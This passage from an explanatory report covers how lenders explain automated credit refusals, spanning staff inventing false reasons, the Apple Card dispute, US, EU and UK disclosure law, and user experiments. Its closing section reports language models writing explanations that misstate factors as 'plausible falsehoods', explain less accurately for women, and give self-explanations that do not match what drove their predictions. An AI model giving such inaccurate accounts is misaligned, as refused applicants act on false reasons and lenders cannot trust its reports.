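Masking does the most damage when the refusal was a mistake. Suppose somebody has typed a customer's monthly income as 310 instead of 3,100. The summary gives low income as the reason, and the consultant can see from the payslip that this makes no sense. That mismatch is the best available sign of the error, and the consultant could correct the entry in a minute. If the consultant covers it up with a story about new thresholds, the customer loses the loan and nobody looks at the figure again. (A sensible income can also be too low for a very large loan, so not every such mismatch is an error.)

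An incorrect entry at the credit bureau is worse, because the next bank will find it too. The customer can ask the bureau for the file and have the entry corrected, but has no reason to do so if staff blame the refusal on inflation instead of giving the true reason.

False reasons can also waste a customer's time when the refusal was correct. One applicant scored 235 on the invented scorecard, 15 points below the cut-off, mainly because of heavy card use. If a consultant blames a new income threshold, the applicant might spend six months working towards a raise, even though income earns no points on that scorecard. With the same card balances, the system would refuse the loan again. The truth would be even more useful to a newcomer refused under the six-month residence rule, who would only have to wait.

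A consultant's guess will sometimes be right, because consultants choose common reasons. If credit history were the true reason for 40 of every 100 refusals, a consultant who always blamed it would be right 40 times and would send the other 60 customers to look for a problem they do not have. All 100 would hear the same confident explanation, so even the 40 could not know to rely on it.

The system's own summary can also be wrong, because it only approximates the decision. But it is the same for every consultant, and the bank can check it against the model, whereas nobody can check a reason that a consultant made up in a meeting and did not write down. Made-up reasons also make it harder for the bank to find errors in its system, because customers who do not know the real reason cannot report that it is wrong.

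### "It's just the algorithm"

Staff who openly blame the system can leave customers just as uninformed, as complaints about the Apple Card showed in November 2019. Apple had launched the credit card that August with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided applications and credit limits. The software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his limit was 20 times as high as that of his wife, Jamie, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar differences.

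In *About the Apple Card*, Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote that she had never paid late, had no debts, and had a higher credit score than her husband. The card's representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score", and gave her no way to make her case. After her husband's posts spread, a manager told her that the company would raise her credit limit to match his, again without a real explanation. Somebody therefore had the authority to change the result, but she reached that person only because of the publicity. She wrote that she felt guilty about this, since most people could not have done the same.

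According to 9to5Mac, Goldman Sachs replied that it assessed each applicant separately on factors such as credit score, income and debt, so members of one family could get different results. Linda Lacewell, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, objected to what the representatives had told customers. "There's no such person called 'The Algorithm'," she said, according to The Financial Brand. Her department opened an investigation.

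Many people took the lack of an explanation as a sign that something was wrong with the model. In RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019), the information scientist Osonde Osoba wrote that the companies behind the card had relied on a black box that could not produce an explanation. He also thought comparing results for different groups would probably have revealed the bias.

The department made such a comparison using data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, and in March 2021 it reported no unlawful discrimination. It found that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. Goldman Sachs could also identify the factors behind its decisions, which according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) included credit scores, income, debts, missed payments and use of existing credit.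 The department called the decisions "explainable, lawful, and consistent with the Bank's credit policy", as Banking Dive reported. However, it criticised the customer service and found that a perceived lack of transparency had undermined customers' trust.

The bank could explain its decisions, but the explanation had not reached the customers who called. One possible cause is that the people who answered the phones were far removed from those who understood the model. In a later order about the card, the CFPB (2024) noted that Goldman Sachs had not outsourced customer contact on a large scale before the launch. That order concerned mistakes in handling disputed transactions, not credit decisions, so it does not show why representatives blamed the algorithm. But an outsourced agent with a script is even further removed from the people who understand the scorecard than a consultant in a German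 branch is.

Lacewell suggested that some couples had misunderstood how credit records work. Authorised users on a spouse's account may wrongly think that they share the spouse's credit profile. A representative could have told customers this in two sentences. This misunderstanding may not explain Heinemeier Hansson's case, since she wrote that she had held credit in the United States far longer than her husband.

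The finding that the bank treated women and men with similar credit characteristics alike does not explain why those characteristics might differ. The department itself warned that the data lenders use to build models can perpetuate unintended bias, according to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021). A customer on the phone could not have known any of this. Staff could say "It's just the algorithm" whether or not the model was fair, so applicants who suspected discrimination had no way to confirm or dismiss the suspicion.

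The Apple Card representatives were honest about who had decided, but their answer was so inadequate that customers complained in public and a regulator investigated. The German consultants gave answers that sounded like proper reasons, and their customers quietly moved to other banks. During the New York investigation, Apple and Goldman Sachs took steps to explain decisions better and to help refused applicants improve their credit. They also changed a policy that had made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

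## What must a lender explain by law, and when must a person review the decision?

An American bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant specific reasons, and blaming the algorithm is not enough. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status and extended two years later to race, religion, age and other grounds. Having to state reasons makes it harder for a lender to hide prejudice, and the applicant can use them to correct a mistake or improve their chances next time. But the bank does not have to have anyone review the application again. In the European Union, borrowers can often insist on human review, in which a person with authority to change an automated decision reconsiders it, but they usually get a full explanation only if they ask.

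### What an American refusal notice must contain

Regulation B, the CFPB's rule on equal credit opportunity, requires a lender to notify the customer when it takes "adverse action". This includes refusing to lend roughly the amount an applicant asked for, or on roughly those terms. It also includes turning down a request for a higher limit, closing an account, or worsening one customer's terms without doing the same to the whole class of accounts. The notice is normally due within 30 days after the lender receives a complete application, and must either give the principal reasons or explain how to get them.

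Many of the people who complained about the Apple Card had received one, but with a low limit. Customers in that situation generally have no right to a notice if they never asked for a particular limit, but they do have that right if they apply for an increase and don't get it.

Under Regulation B, a lender cannot explain a refusal just by saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score or failed its internal standards. The lender must therefore tell the applicant with 235 points about card use and length of credit history, not just the cut-off of 250. The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. That phrase comes from the regulation's official commentary, and the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) relied on it heavily.

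A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, adds duties when a report from a credit bureau contributed to the refusal. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the file and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four, in order of importance.

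Those key factors explain the bureau's score, which may not be why the lender refused the loan. For example, a late payment might have lowered an applicant's score, while the lender refused them because their income was too small for the loan. The commentary therefore does not let a lender use the key factors as its statement of reasons, so one refusal can produce two different lists, one of key factors and one of reasons.

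The lender must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. In the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, the CJEU treated a bureau's score as the decision because lenders almost always followed it.

An applicant's rights can depend on who supplied the information behind a refusal. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), if a lender refuses a borrower after looking at rental history in a consumer report, it must identify the company that supplied the report. If the lender instead saw rent payments leaving the applicant's bank account, there is no such company to name, and the applicant has to rely on the reasons given under ECOA.

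Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A recent immigrant, for example, may have paid every rent bill on time and still have a short American rental history. A model that penalises short histories would then count national origin against the applicant without using it as an input. A refusal notice that gave "length of rental history" as the reason would be accurate, but the applicant could not tell from it how the model treated other immigrants.

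### Do the rules for complex models still stand?

The CFPB issued two circulars on what these duties mean for lenders that use machine learning. Under the first, 2022-03, a lender must give specific principal reasons for a refusal even if its algorithm is complex. A lender therefore breaks the law if it refuses people using a model it does not understand well enough to give those reasons.

In the second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB addressed the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusal. It said that if the true reason is not on the list, the lender must change the form or write that reason in rather than tick the closest one, even if the true reason will surprise the customer.

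The circular's examples show how specific the CFPB wanted lenders to be. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to mention the type of shop or goods. In 2008, well before modern machine learning, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

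Neither circular stands. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. This changed less than it might seem, because most of the second circular repeated rules that appear elsewhere:

| Point in the circulars | Where it comes from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones | ECOA and Regulation B | In force |
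| Reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored | Official commentary | In force |
| Ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough if it is not the true one | Notes to the sample forms in Regulation B | In force |
| The lender must state the true reason even if its link to repayment is unclear | Official commentary | In force |
| A complex model is no excuse for missing reasons | CFPB's reading of the law | Withdrawn, but the rules contain no exception for complex models |
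| "Insufficient projected income" is probably too vague for a refusal over someone's profession | CFPB's reading of the law | Withdrawn |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague for a cut over where someone shops | CFPB's reading of the law | Withdrawn |

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) likewise concluded that the withdrawal did not change the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations. The circulars had never bound lenders. They were policy statements meant to get the many agencies that enforce consumer law to interpret it the same way.

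Lenders have gained some room to argue about how specific a reason must be. The German bank's "unstable financial situation" would probably still fail in the United States, because it could mean almost anything about a customer's finances. "Purchasing history" is harder to judge, and a lender can now defend it without having to explain why the regulator's own example doesn't apply.

Lenders are probably also less likely to be caught than before. When the CFPB withdrew the documents, it said it did not intend to prioritise enforcing them, although it might reissue some. Bank regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can also enforce the law, and ECOA lets applicants sue. But an applicant who sues has to know that the stated reason was wrong, which is hard to tell from the notice alone.

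Others in the field still treat the duty as binding. FinRegLab (2026), an organisation that studies financial technology, wrote in April that machine-learning underwriting must comply with both credit laws, and that the notice must explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately. It also wants lenders to check that an explanation technique is reliable in the context where they use it. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked regulators in August to enforce the existing requirement and to reject the claim that a complex model excuses a lender from it.

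### The 2026 change to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB adopted three changes to Regulation B as proposed in November 2025, and they took effect on 21 July. None concerns the notice of reasons, but one affects what an applicant can do with a reason.

That change removes disparate-impact liability, under which a lender could break the law by using a neutral rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no adequate justification. The old commentary mentioned that applicants could challenge neutral factors in credit scoring this way. In the earlier example of two groups and one cut-off, group B could have asked the lender to justify approving fewer of the group's reliable borrowers. Under the new rule, group B has no such claim under ECOA, but a lender still breaks the law if it uses race itself or treats people differently because of it.

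The CFPB points out in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that ECOA lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied only on reports from the congressional committees that drafted the law. One of these, a Senate report, stated that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers effects, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

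Better Markets objects that models discriminate largely through neutral-looking data, so analysing their effects is often the only way to find discrimination. This is a strong point about detection, because a model with no field for race leaves no record of an intention to discriminate. It does not answer the CFPB's point about the statute's wording, so Better Markets wants Congress to write disparate impact into law. Mortgage applicants have another route, because the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

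The other two changes narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict for-profit lenders' special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The narrower ban matters to staff who talk to customers because it covers only statements of an intention to discriminate. A remark that merely leaves someone with a bad impression no longer breaks it. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the CFPB received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the rule.

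### A reason, but no second look

US law gives a refused applicant no general right to have a person reconsider the application. If an employee left a zero off the applicant's monthly income, for example, a correct notice would give income as a principal reason for the refusal, and the applicant might well realise there was a mistake. Asking the credit bureau to correct its records would not help, because the error is in the bank's own file. The applicant can point out the error and hope the bank looks again, or can reapply.

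If an applicant disputes an error in their credit record, the bureau must investigate, but correcting the record does not reopen the loan application. The applicant has to apply again unless the lender chooses to reconsider. Many lenders do, and it is often in their interest because they lose business when they wrongly refuse a customer.

### What American bank examiners look for

Bank supervisors could make lenders test their models and explanations even when no customer complains. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a wrong model or misuses a sound one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the new version in *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026).

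The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Scorecards built from repayment records and systems of decision trees fit that definition, but fixed rules with no such theory behind them do not. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider it new and quickly changing. The guidance could therefore cover a bank's scoring model but not the language model that drafts the refusal letter or the agent that reads the payslips.

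The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which included an appendix on compliance. The agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework suited language models badly but argues that the agencies should not have removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents, and that the bank will have to invent its own answer. Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion because it leaves banks to govern the riskiest and least understood systems by themselves.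 ECOA still applies to systems excluded from the guidance, so the reasons in a notice must be true even if a language model writes it.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who look at how banks use AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what others call artificial intelligence, so the term can cover a credit model as well as a more advanced system.

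The OCC's supervisory framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, according to a law firm's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Examiners are to judge a system by the consequences of a mistake, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, not by how sophisticated it is. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) gives the OCC's example that a simple agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model for internal use. By the same reasoning, a simple scorecard that refuses applicants without human review could deserve more attention than a powerful language model that summarises files for an underwriter.

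The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, as when an underwriter approves every refusal. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in, as when an analyst watches the daily refusal rate and can switch the system off. Only the underwriter would have a chance to notice a missing zero in an applicant's income. The OCC lets each bank choose between the two kinds of oversight according to the risk.

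The OCC acknowledges that complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, but maintains that a bank's legal obligations stay the same. The framework creates no new requirements, though Schroeder notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

Later that month, Better Markets said that the OCC's framework ignores the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It also said that the OCC had left out the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks, and had been inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

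The complaint about inconsistency looks justified. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, examiners should not require a bank to define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet the board "may establish" one. The complaint about responsibility is only partly fair, because the framework does discuss accountable executives, though it describes options for the board rather than duties. The OCC mentions the problem of unexplained refusals but gives examiners no test for it, such as comparing a sample of notices with what the model did.

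Better Markets also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. American law already entitles applicants to that explanation, as the group itself had said in August. The audits would add more, because an outsider with access to the model could check whether the reasons lenders give applicants are true.

### How much of the method a European applicant can see

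The right of access in EU privacy law lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She spent years trying to learn how the firm had reached that result.

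The CJEU held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which an American notice does not have to include.

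The CJEU also limited companies' ability to withhold an explanation by citing trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not replace this case-by-case weighing with a general rule.

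Under the ruling, the company that benefits from secrecy no longer decides what stays secret, though the authority can still conclude that some details should. An applicant who needs a car this month also gains little from a right that may take a complaint and a lawsuit to enforce.

### A right to a person, even if one was already involved

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers a more practical right. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Each member state has to write it into national law, so procedures will differ.

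When a lender refuses an application, it must tell the consumer without delay. If the creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing, the lender must say so and explain the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

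The directive gives a right to review whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. If a front-desk employee at a German bank confirms a red light, the bank can argue that the employee made the decision and that Article 22 therefore does not apply, but it still owes the customer an explanation and a review under the directive.

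Lenders that use systems like Main Finance's CleverLoan will need someone who can review the decision, if they have not already arranged this. Most of Main Finance's small loans would fall under the directive, and its consultants can listen to a customer but cannot review the decision. The reviewer does not have to approve the loan, and a bank could technically comply by having an employee confirm every refusal after a glance. The directive therefore does not solve the problem Green described, in which people formally oversee a system but seldom correct it.

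The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except systems that detect fraud. The company that develops such a system must document and test it, manage its risks, and design it so that a person can oversee it and, where appropriate, disregard or reverse its output. A lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These could be a few analysts at head office, so the Act does not restore discretion to every loan officer. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

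The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, where other EU law does not already provide one. This right applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines partly by their ability to infer how to produce their output. A lender that uses a simple points table can argue that its scorecard is not AI. The rights to an explanation under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive do not depend on whether the system is AI, so for most consumer loans the applicant would lose little if the lender won that argument.

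### Fines for refusals that nobody explained

German data protection authorities have fined lenders for failing to explain automated refusals. In 2023 Berlin's commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its software turned down a credit card application from a man with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank gave him general information about its scoring but would not say what had counted against him. In 2025 Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and then answered their questions inadequately.

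Both fines were for poor explanations, and neither authority had to find that the applicants deserved a card. These customers pressed for an answer and took the matter to a regulator, unlike the puzzled customers in Mayer and colleagues' study. Few people do that over a credit card, so the number of fines is a poor guide to how often lenders fail to explain their decisions.

### The United Kingdom's lighter version

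Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A lender no longer has to fit a fully automated decision into one of a few exceptions, unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data such as health records. For other decisions, it can generally use any of the ordinary legal grounds for handling personal data, including its own legitimate interests.

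In exchange, when a decision has significant effects, the lender must give people information about it and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement", and under the Act lenders must consider how far profiling determined the outcome. Approving whatever the screen shows should not count as meaningful involvement, which fits the Information Commissioner's Office's older advice on rubber-stamping. If an underwriter gave the file a brief but genuine look, the borrower has no right to a second review under these provisions, although a borrower in the EU now would have one.

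Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a British lender that refuses a loan because of information from a credit bureau must say so and give the bureau's contact details, a duty similar to part of the American one. The lender does not have to list its principal reasons at the same time. Under data protection law, the applicant can ask for the logic of a solely automated decision, but British courts do not have to follow the CJEU's 2025 ruling on how full the answer should be.

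In their 2020 guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute went further than the law by advising organisations to train the staff who use an AI system's results, so that they understand its limits and can explain a decision to the person it affects.

### The employee at the counter

The regimes differ in when they apply and in what the customer gets:

| | What triggers the duty | What the lender must explain | Must a person review the decision? | Must the employee facing the customer be able to explain it? |
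|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ECOA | Refusal or other adverse action, by software or by staff | Specific principal reasons, in the notice or on request | No | No |
| United States, Fair Credit Reporting Act | Adverse action that relies on a consumer report | The bureau's name, plus the score and its key factors if the lender used one | No, though the bureau must investigate disputed entries | No |
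| EU, GDPR | Solely automated decision with significant effects | The logic actually applied, on request | In most lending cases, if the customer asks | No |
| EU, Consumer Credit Directive | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision, on request | Yes, if the customer asks | No, but someone at the lender must |
| EU, AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | High-risk AI used to assess creditworthiness | The system's role and the decision's main elements, on request, where no other EU law covers this | The lender must assign competent overseers, but they need not review each case | No |
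| United Kingdom, 2025 Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes, if the customer asks | No, though guidance recommends training |

In every row of the table, the lender has the duty to explain, so a department the customer never meets can fulfil it by letter. Branch staff could tell an American customer that they were refused because inflation had raised the income threshold, and a letter three weeks later could give the real reason, card debt. The letter would satisfy ECOA, and although the invented reason might break laws against deceiving consumers, nobody would find out unless the customer noticed the contradiction and complained.

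The Consumer Credit Directive entitles customers of European banks to a clear explanation of the actual assessment if they ask for one. A branch consultant who makes up a threshold has not given that explanation. Banks whose branch staff receive these requests must therefore either show them enough of the real reasons to answer truthfully or tell them to pass the question to someone who knows.

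## What would give customers and staff explanations they can use?

An explanation can meet a lender's legal duties and still be useless to the person who reads it. A useful explanation helps refused customers notice a mistake or work out what to do next, and gives the employee at the counter something true to tell them. A large British experiment tested what people could do with an explanation, whereas many studies measure how people feel about it.

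### Which explanations help people spot a wrong refusal?

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in Britain. The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked each to imagine being the applicant in five invented credit card applications. For each application, participants saw the applicant's true details, the lender's decision and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

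Each participant saw one of four explanations, chosen at random. The full list showed all the data the algorithm could have used, with sources and the average for past applicants, but not which items affected the decision. The factor table showed only the items that affected the decision, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the applicant. The combined table added sources and averages to the factor table. The last version also gave the exact rule, such as approving anyone with no recent debt collection accounts and no recent late payments.

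Two of the five decisions were correct, and at least 93% of participants accepted them whichever explanation they saw. The other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, it refused someone who earned £180,000 and used 11% of their credit limit, purely because of debt collection accounts. In the last, it ignored an income of £280,000. The table shows how many participants challenged each of these refusals:

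| Mistake | Full list | Factor table | Combined table | Combined table and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| One factor counted too much | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Important factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Correct answers, all five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

The full list was the best explanation for challenging flawed logic, but it made wrong data slightly harder to spot. Belton and colleagues suggest that a false entry stands out more in a short table, and that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. The experiment was not designed to test either idea. Part of the result may have a simpler cause. Everyone could see the £280,000 income in the applicant's profile, but only the full list put it next to the average for past applicants of about £43,000.

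The combined table raises the share of people who challenge wrong data by only 2 or 3 percentage points compared with the full list, but that could still matter if wrong data is the more common mistake. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people because of wrong data and 100 because its model ignores something important. With the combined table, 30 more people would challenge the wrong data and 15 fewer would challenge the ignored factor. The best explanation therefore depends on how often a lender's system makes each kind of mistake.

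The correct refusal in the experiment was also an easy case. That applicant earned £21,117, was using 96% of their credit limit and had four recent debt collection accounts. The results don't show whether people can tell a correct refusal from a wrong one when the score is close to the cut-off.

Participants were poor judges of how well an explanation had helped them. Of those who saw the full list, 72% felt confident about challenging a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups, which did worse. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) measured only perceptions, in a pilot with 58 people who read about refused loans. Average trust rose from 2.9 to 3.8 out of 5 when the explanation added the ranking of factors and some counterfactuals to the applicant's data. A lender that asks customers which letter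 they prefer could choose one that makes them less likely to notice a mistake. Testing what customers do with a letter avoids this, and FCA rules already require lenders to test their communications where appropriate.

### Telling customers what to do next

A customer who has been correctly refused needs advice more than a way to challenge the decision. Singh and colleagues asked 54 online workers to act as loan officers and rank three explanations for each of 15 customers. The first gave only the threshold, such as the income that would have been enough. The second added a general suggestion, such as reducing total debt, and the third added a specific step, such as paying off the car loan. The workers ranked the specific step first in 49% of the 810 cases, the general suggestion in 26% and the threshold alone in 25%.

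Participants liked advice much less when the problem was income. One customer earned $30,000 and needed $42,000, and the suggested steps included finding a second job or getting a promotion. Several participants found this condescending, and one said he might not be able to increase his income. The participants were neither loan officers nor refused customers, and the study measured their preferences without testing whether the advice would have led to a loan.

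Advice based on a true reason for refusal can still fail. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States but has too much in savings and owns a suitable home. Either fact alone rules the family out. If the explanation mentions only the savings, the family can bring them below the limit, apply again and be refused again. Arunkumar V examined seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits. In six of them, when two or more reasons for refusal applied, correcting only one almost never led to approval.

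A lender's policy rules work in the same way. A bankrupt applicant who asks for more than the maximum loan has to fix both problems. On a scorecard, however, extra points for one factor can make up for a shortage in another. The applicant with 235 points could pass by cutting card use from 85% to 40% of the limits, which adds 20 points. An applicant with 220 points who made the same change would reach only 240, below the cut-off of 250. Both could receive a notice that lists card use and length of credit history without showing whether improving one would be enough. The lender can check before sending the letter by rerunning the application with the suggested change.

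### Models simple enough to read

A lender could make its decisions easier to explain by using a model that people can read, such as a short scorecard, though this usually loses some accuracy. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, compared a readable model, logistic regression, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on 39,239 loans from the American marketplace LendingClub. At each model's best cut-off, the share of defaulters flagged exceeded the share of repayers flagged by 29 percentage points for logistic regression and 40 for XGBoost. For instance, a lender that refused 60% of future defaulters might also refuse 31% of good borrowers with logistic regression, but 20% with XGBoost.

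That gap is probably wider than a bank would see. Scorecard builders divide each factor into bands, each with its own weight of evidence, which lets a simple model follow uneven patterns in the data. Geng and colleagues did not describe doing this. The 2015 benchmark's gain of 3 to 5 points on the 100-point ranking measure came from several datasets.

Making an already complex model more complex may improve it very little. Pratama and Tseng combined five models and improved on the best single one by 1.4 points on the ranking measure. But at the cut-offs they chose, the combination identified only six more of 1,422 defaulters than a random forest, a simpler collection of decision trees. The cost of wrong decisions fell by less than 2%, and the choice of cut-off mattered more than the choice of model. A random forest isn't readable either, so this result doesn't show that a scorecard would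 have done as well.

Some lenders could compromise by keeping a logistic regression and adding a limited number of effects taken from decision trees, as *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes. On a scorecard, such an effect could be an extra row that deducts points for heavy card use combined with a short credit history. Staff could still read the scorecard, although each added combination would make it longer.

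The main objection to readable models is that people may read them and still miss what is wrong. Belton and colleagues' algorithm was a small decision tree with rules that fit in a sentence, yet the participants who saw the rule were the worst at challenging its flaws. An employee also can't learn from a readable model whether the card balance is correct, what caused it, or why managers set the cut-off at 250. The model helps staff only if the bank lets them see it, and Main Finance did not.

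### Language models that write the reasons

A language model can turn a list of factors into a letter or answer a customer's questions, but to do this accurately it needs the factors computed for the decision. Geng and colleagues gave three language models the ranked factors behind loan predictions and asked them to return the list. One of the 3,000 answers contained an error, naming a factor that covered the past two months instead of two years. When the researchers withheld the ranking and asked for the four most important of 24 factors, the models found between 6% and 23% of them on average, compared with about 17% for random choice. Showing the models two worked examples raised the best result to 52%.

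Listing the factors behind a refusal is much easier than writing a letter that explains them. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write explanations for 100 refused applicants from the German Credit data. For each applicant, the models received the three main factors, with Shapley values showing how much each had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether a factor raised or lowered the risk for 98% of the factors, and GPT-4o mini did so for 60.5%. Even at 98% accuracy, roughly one in 17 letters covering three factors would contain a mistake if the errors were independent.

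Most of the mistakes were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, which sounds wrong, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. Across four datasets, including two on education and one on employment, 86% of the errors in direction presented a factor in someone's favour as a reason for the refusal. A customer who believed a letter that gave the lack of a checking account as a reason might open one without improving their chances.

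Weaker models can also explain decisions less accurately for some groups than for others. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the main factor whether or not it was. The main factor was more often something else for women, so the model identified it correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women. Hiding the applicant's sex would not fix this, because the model's answers depended on other facts in the file. The two most accurate models showed no such differences between groups.

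Leaving out a reason can be as serious as getting one wrong. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official commentary on Regulation B bars lenders from omitting any factor that was a principal reason for a refusal. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on refusals with several independent reasons. In 92% to 99% of cases, the leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, named enough of the reasons to make a successful new application possible. Small open models did so in 23% to 70% of cases. The leading models' average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

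Naming enough reasons doesn't guarantee that the advice works. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, following the advice exactly as written led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases. The tests used benefit and access rules, not loans, but the remedies are easy to apply to lending. Asking for every reason helped the weaker models, and supplying all the computed reasons helped more. The lender can also have a second language model check whether acting on the letter would work. A strong model could usually tell whether it would, but models that checked whether the reasons were true approved most explanations, including ones that would have led to another refusal.

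Letting the language model make the lending decision as well is riskier. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open models predict whether LendingClub borrowers would repay. The models' own explanations often did not match the factors that had influenced their predictions.

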